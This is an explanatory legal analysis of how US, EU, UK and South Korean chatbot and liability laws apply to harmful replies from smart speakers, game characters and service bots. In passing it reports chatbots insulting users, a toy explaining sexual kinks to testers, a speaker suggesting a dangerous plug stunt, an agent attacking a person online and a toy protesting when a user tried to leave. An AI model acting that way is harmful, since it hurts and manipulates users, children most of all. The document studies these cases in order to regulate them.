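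The European Commission also proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for their return. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak comparing harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody calls innovative. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the EU's AI Act is enough. The charger comparison supports the EU's existing product directive. The argument for a further law is that this directive leaves out harms such as lost money and discrimination.

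### "You are useless. Give up." in court

Suppose the three people who heard this sentence from a chatbot each went to a lawyer.

| Setting | Who could face a claim | Best claim | Is distress alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home speaker, to a nine-year-old | The assistant's deployer, the device maker and perhaps the model developer | Product liability or negligence | Almost certainly not |
| Fantasy warlord, to an adult player | The studio and perhaps the model developer | None on these facts | No |
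| Parcel firm's bot, to a customer | The parcel firm | Misrepresentation, if the customer lost money | Almost certainly not |

If the nine-year-old cried and was fine by bedtime, the family has good reason to complain but a very weak legal case. Their case would be stronger if a doctor later diagnosed an anxiety disorder and the log showed weeks of similar replies, because a single insult would rarely explain a lasting illness. In the EU, they could then claim from the makers of the speaker and the assistant without proving carelessness. In the United States, their best argument would be about the design, for example a child profile that failed to switch on the filter. If the company had advertised the speaker as safe for children, they might at least get their money back.

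The player has no case because the warlord did what players expect of a villain. If the player had typed that they wanted to die, the warlord had told them to give up, and they had then hurt themselves, the claim would resemble Garcia's. The studio's lawyers would argue that the line was fiction and that the player was already in danger. The family's lawyers would ask why the game had no way to make the warlord break character when a player mentioned suicide.

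The parcel firm can't blame its bot if other courts follow *Moffatt*, but the customer can't claim for the insult alone. "Give up" might matter if the customer took it as advice, dropped a valid claim and missed the deadline. Even then, the phrase is vague, and a court might find it unreasonable to rely on an outburst. "We do not refund lost parcels" would be a much better basis for a misrepresentation claim if it was false. The customer's right to compensation for the parcel doesn't depend on anything the bot said.

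## Finding out what regulators require

A regulator can act against a company even when nobody could win damages. New York's coming ban on chatbot toys, for instance, requires no proof that a toy injured anyone. But legislators wrote most of the new US laws with companion apps such as Replika in mind, so a reviewer first has to check whether a law covers the smart speaker, game character or agent. The reviewer then checks the exemptions, which duty the company may have broken, and when that duty begins.

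### What California counts as a companion chatbot

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), is the first law to check. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Its duties apply to the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in California. The operator is usually the deployer, so a developer that only rents out its model probably has no duties under SB 243.

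The definition depends on what a system can do, so a general assistant may qualify even if nobody advertises it as a friend. The trade group TechNet complained about this while legislators were considering the bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, reports that TechNet asked whether a chatbot that conducts mock job interviews meets a social need, and whether one that draws on earlier queries can sustain a relationship. The final text does not settle either question.

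SB 243 exempts some smart speakers, game characters and business bots, but each exemption has conditions. The law covers a product that fails those conditions only if it also meets the main definition.

### When a speaker loses its exemption

The speaker exemption covers a "stand-alone consumer electronic device" that works as a speaker and a voice-activated assistant. The device must not sustain a relationship across interactions, and its replies must not be "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". An older Alexa that set timers and read out sports scores met these conditions, except when it occasionally told a joke.

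Alexa+ probably doesn't. It can keep the context of a conversation for days, and the four-year-old in Texas often asked Alexa for silly stories, presumably because she enjoyed them. Amazon could answer that memory alone is not a relationship, and that legislators can't have meant every reply that pleases a user. A court might well accept the second argument, but it would be harder to convince if there were logs of Alexa+ asking a lonely user every evening about the previous day's troubles.

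The exemption also protects fewer speakers than it seems to. A speaker that can't sustain a relationship falls outside the main definition anyway, and one that does loses the exemption. The exemption therefore matters only for a speaker that could sustain a relationship but doesn't, perhaps because its owner has turned off its memory. Even then, the speaker must avoid emotional replies to qualify. Someone complaining about a speaker should therefore save any evidence of what it remembered from earlier days.

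### When a game character loses its exemption

A video game character is exempt if its replies are limited to the game and it "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct" or keep up a dialogue on anything else unrelated to the game.

Whether a game character is exempt depends largely on how a court reads "cannot". The word could mean that the character is incapable of leaving the subject, or that the studio has built in reasonable limits. The first reading fits the word better, but it would exempt hardly any character that runs on a language model, because a determined player can usually get it to do so. Epic's instructions to Darth Vader, for example, banned sexual language, yet players reported that he mentioned "gay porn". Under the second reading, a careful studio keeps the exemption even when a player gets around its limits.

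The strict reading would also create a problem when a player says they want to die. The character should drop the story and give a crisis number, but it would then arguably be discussing self-harm. The studio can avoid this by having separate software pause the character and show a fixed message.

Under SB 243, a video game needs a screen, which can be its own monitor, a television or a computer monitor. A spoken adventure game on an Echo Dot has no screen, so its characters would have to qualify for the speaker exemption instead.

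### When a service bot or agent loses its exemption

Business bots keep their exemption most easily. It covers a bot "used only for customer service", for a business's operations, or for a few similar purposes such as technical assistance. It doesn't require the bot to be unable to discuss other subjects. DPD's bot swore and wrote a poem, but DPD offered it only to help customers, so a similar bot would probably be exempt today.

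A bank would lose the exemption if it also promoted its service bot as someone to chat with for company. The charity behind Tessa could hardly have used the exemption, because Tessa's job was to help people avoid eating disorders. The charity would instead have had to argue that Tessa could not sustain a relationship. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that companies can't be sure when repeated interactions with a customer become "sustained".

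SB 243 is a law for companion chatbots, so it gives little help to a stranger whom an agent insults online. The deployer of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for example, ran it to write code and did not offer it to the public as a companion, and Shambaugh was not its user.

### Why legislators added the exemptions

Amendments on 4 September 2025 added the exemptions for speakers and games, a week before the legislature passed the bill. The official analysis gives no reason for them. Industry pressure is a likely but unproven explanation, since TechNet and other trade groups had complained that the definition was too broad and the amendments met part of that complaint.

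The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support over the amendments. It wrote that chatbots in video games were "already interacting problematically with kids", and objected to exempting speakers such as Amazon's Alexa products. It also opposed removing independent audits, weakening notices and protections for minors, and delaying reporting duties until July 2027. The group was right that the exemptions would make the law harder to enforce, since a company can now argue about whether it meets the conditions for an exemption before it has to defend its chatbot. But the group probably overestimated how much the exemptions would protect a speaker like Alexa+.

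### What SB 243 requires

If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

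This last duty is so narrow that a chatbot's reply could sexualise a child without breaching it. For example, the teddy bear Kumma explained kinks and asked which would be the most fun to explore, but it showed no images and gave no direct instruction.

Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. This may include bystanders. The $1,000 minimum helps people whose losses are small, but they still have to show that the operator broke one of these duties.

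### California's new law on risks to children

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so a speaker, character or bot exempt from SB 243 is also exempt from Adam's Law.

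From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, serious intrusions on privacy, illegal discrimination, and "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child".

In an April letter on SB 1119 (2026), CalChamber's business coalition argued that the emotional-harm standard would be incredibly difficult to apply because children's resilience and development vary so widely. The legislature kept the standard. The objection is fair for borderline replies, since teasing that amuses a 17-year-old may deeply hurt a seven-year-old, but an operator can test its chatbot separately for different age groups.

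Operators that let children use a companion chatbot have further duties:

- By default, the chatbot must not carry memories of one conversation into the next, and a child can use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and there are special rules on memory for users aged 16 and 17.
- The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, drinking or disordered eating, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, or claiming to have emotions.
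- There must be a way for third parties to report an incident, which gives bystanders somewhere to complain.

The time and memory limits make sense because safeguards often weaken in long conversations. But they may be hard to apply on a family speaker, which would have to track each child's use separately to enforce the two-hour daily limit.

Under the enacted text, an operator faced with a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher describes a stricter rule, under which operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. If the operator knows that a child has died or been seriously hurt by self-harm because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which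 will help anyone who later investigates what caused the harm.

Companies must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt, including many toy makers and small game studios. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 2,000 children, the maximum would be $10 million. A child can sue for actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

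Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, probably from 1 January 2027, because most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. The new protections start on 1 July 2027. Between those dates, an operator would apparently have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break. The protocol on suicide and self-harm stays in force throughout.

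### New York's twelve banned features

New York already had a law on AI companions from 2025. WSHU (2025) reports that it requires companies to find ways to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, and the Future of Privacy Forum adds that companies must tell users at the start and every three hours that they are talking to an AI. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

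The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface, "including via writing or sound", that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The system doesn't need to be capable of a relationship, and the text exempts neither smart speakers nor games. A generative home assistant and a talking game villain both fit this definition.

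The law bans twelve features for users under 18. They are features that:

- suggest that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present replies as the chatbot's personal opinions, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions without being asked
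- use personal or health information that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceive minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies in regulations
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or not seeking help
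- put keeping the user engaged above safety
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

The ban on seeming alive could cause problems for almost every game character. Darth Vader, for example, is a fictional human. If Epic's grumpy cat told a 14-year-old in New York that it missed its owner, it would be claiming to feel an emotion, which the law forbids if read literally, even though the line is harmless. A studio would probably argue that the First Amendment protects such lines, or ask the attorney general for a narrower interpretation.

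Home assistants have trouble with memory. If a child tells a speaker on Monday that they are anxious about a test, the speaker can't use that on Tuesday to ask how they feel. Miko 3's protest when a tester tried to leave would probably count as an emotional appeal if a child heard it.

New York exempts customer-service bots only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". DPD's bot could write a poem about the company, so it would probably not be exempt there, though it probably would be in California. In New York, DPD would have to remove the banned features or keep them from minors.

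Before offering features that are banned for minors, the operator must have used an accepted method to determine that the user is an adult. Not knowing the user's age is no excuse, and a ticked box marked "I am over 18" isn't enough. On a shared speaker, the adult who set up the account may have proved their age, but the person talking may be a six-year-old. The safest course for the company is to switch these features off for any voice it hasn't linked to a verified adult.

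Only the attorney general can bring a case under S9051B's enforcement section. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order the company to give up its profits or destroy data it obtained unlawfully. The text has no rule for counting violations. If each banned reply counts as a violation, 400 replies could cost a company $10 million. Terms of use can't waive this liability.

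The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill covered voice assistants, tutoring tools and customer-service bots, which it said did not pose the dangers of companion chatbots. It was right that the definition was broad, but the claim about danger goes too far, since Raine was using ChatGPT, a general assistant. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum makes a more precise criticism, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a smart speaker that tells a child "Well done, that's right" may be flattering the child or just confirming that a sum is correct.

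### An insult may break none of these laws

Suppose again that a home speaker tells a nine-year-old, "You are useless. Give up." SB 243 has no rule against insults. Adam's Law has a duty to prevent excessive praise but none to prevent abuse, although a good risk assessment should identify a chatbot that repeatedly humiliates children. New York's law also bans flattery, but to apply it to this insult, the attorney general could only try to argue that "you are useless" is a personal opinion.

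The answer changes if the child has just mentioned self-harm, because "give up" could then promote it. New York bans replies that promote self-harm, and California requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent them. Legislators were responding mainly to suicides and to children's dependence on chatbots, so their laws deal with those dangers much better than with plain cruelty.

### Two bans on chatbot toys

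New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on chatbot toys on 24 November 2026. It takes effect 90 days later, on 22 February 2027, so shops can still sell the toys for Christmas 2026. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, quotes her concern that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas". *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that her office also cited a consumer group's tests.

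California acted first, with a ban that became law on 10 September and lasts until 1 January 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). It covers toys for children under 16, while New York uses a federal definition of children's toys that stops at age 12. California also lets injured people sue, but in New York only the attorney general can enforce the law.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) bans a toy only if it contains an "AI companion", a term from the state's 2025 law for a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship. That definition refers to remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The ban is therefore narrower than the governor's office suggested when it described the ban as covering toys that "use the internet to hold conversations with kids". The Miko 3 that testers bought in 2025 forgot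 most of what they told it, so its maker could have argued that the ban wouldn't apply, even though a toy with little memory can still tell a child where to find matches. California's ban has a similar weakness because it uses SB 243's definition.

New York's penalty is up to $15,000 a day for each violation, so a single violation that continues for 30 days could bring a penalty of up to $450,000. The ban on selling applies to everyone, but the enforcement section refers only to operators, meaning those who operate or provide the AI companion in the toy. A shop that argued it was only a seller would be taking a considerable risk, since supplying a toy with a chatbot inside could count as providing the chatbot.

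The toy industry took part in the negotiations over these laws. The Canadian Toy Association's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* reports that the Toy Association, its US counterpart, was working with an industry coalition on California's wider chatbot bills. The toy ban then covered products for everyone under 18, but legislators later lowered the limit to 16. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the Civil Justice Association of California among the ban's opponents, and pediatricians and consumer groups among its supporters.

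Toy makers' best objection to a moratorium is that it treats good and bad products alike. Kumma improved greatly between 2025 and 2026, and a moratorium wouldn't reward a company for fixing its toy. But the Alilo bunny failed again a year after its maker promised a review, and parents in a shop can't tell which toys have been fixed. A required safety test would deal with both problems, but someone would first have to write one that catches failures an hour into a conversation.

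### Enforcement so far

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The order did not cover Amazon or any toy maker, so the inquiry is of limited use to someone with a complaint about a smart speaker or a toy.

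Eight states went further in October 2026 and sued OpenAI. ABC News reports that they accuse the company of violating state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. No court has decided the case yet. Ordinary consumer protection laws matter for all three settings because they have no exemption for speakers or games. SB 243 leaves these laws in place, so a product exempt from SB 243 can still face a similar lawsuit.

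A family can report a problem to a regulator directly. S9051B requires New York's attorney general to maintain a website for complaints, and California's attorney general must set up a similar system for companion chatbots by 1 January 2028. A useful complaint includes the exact reply, the child's age, the active profile and the state where the child was at the time, since New York's law doesn't apply to someone who uses the chatbot outside New York.

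President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and Congress could still pass a law that overrides state AI laws.

### Rules outside the United States

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Parliament's guide to the act gives the example of voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children. Alexa's suggestion about the penny and the plug resembles this, though a single accidental reply may not amount to exploiting a child's age. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. An insult by itself breaks neither rule. The EU's separate product liability directive covers compensation for injuries.

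Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search services and content that users share. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the act also applies to chatbots that users create and make available to others, and to AI tools that search several websites. It could therefore cover a character that a Fortnite creator publishes for other players, but normally not a parcel firm's private service bot. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. A reviewer should check how far that change has progressed. Those duties would still not apply to most insults, which are legal.

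In South Korea, where the Luda scandal occurred, the AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI and must label the product's output. These duties apply to speakers, games and service bots, but a company can meet them by labelling correctly, even if its chatbot is abusive. A case like Luda's might therefore still depend on privacy law.

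### The three settings under the main laws

In this table, "exempt" includes products that fall outside a law's definition. The entries apply to products that generate replies live and, for the laws on minors, to users under 18.

| Law | Smart home assistant | Game character | Automated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 and Adam's Law | Unclear; probably covered if it remembers users and holds personal conversations | Exempt if it cannot leave the subject of the game; otherwise unclear | Exempt if used only for customer service or similar work; otherwise unclear |
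| New York, S9051B | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless it is a service bot that cannot leave its subject |
| California and New York, toy bans | Exempt, unless it is also a toy | Exempt | Exempt |
| EU, AI Act's duty to disclose | Covered | Covered, unless the AI is obvious | Covered if it deals directly with people |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Covered if it searches several websites; otherwise unclear | Covered if users create and share it; otherwise unclear | Unclear, pending the extension to all chatbots |
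| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Covered | Covered | Covered if a business provides it |
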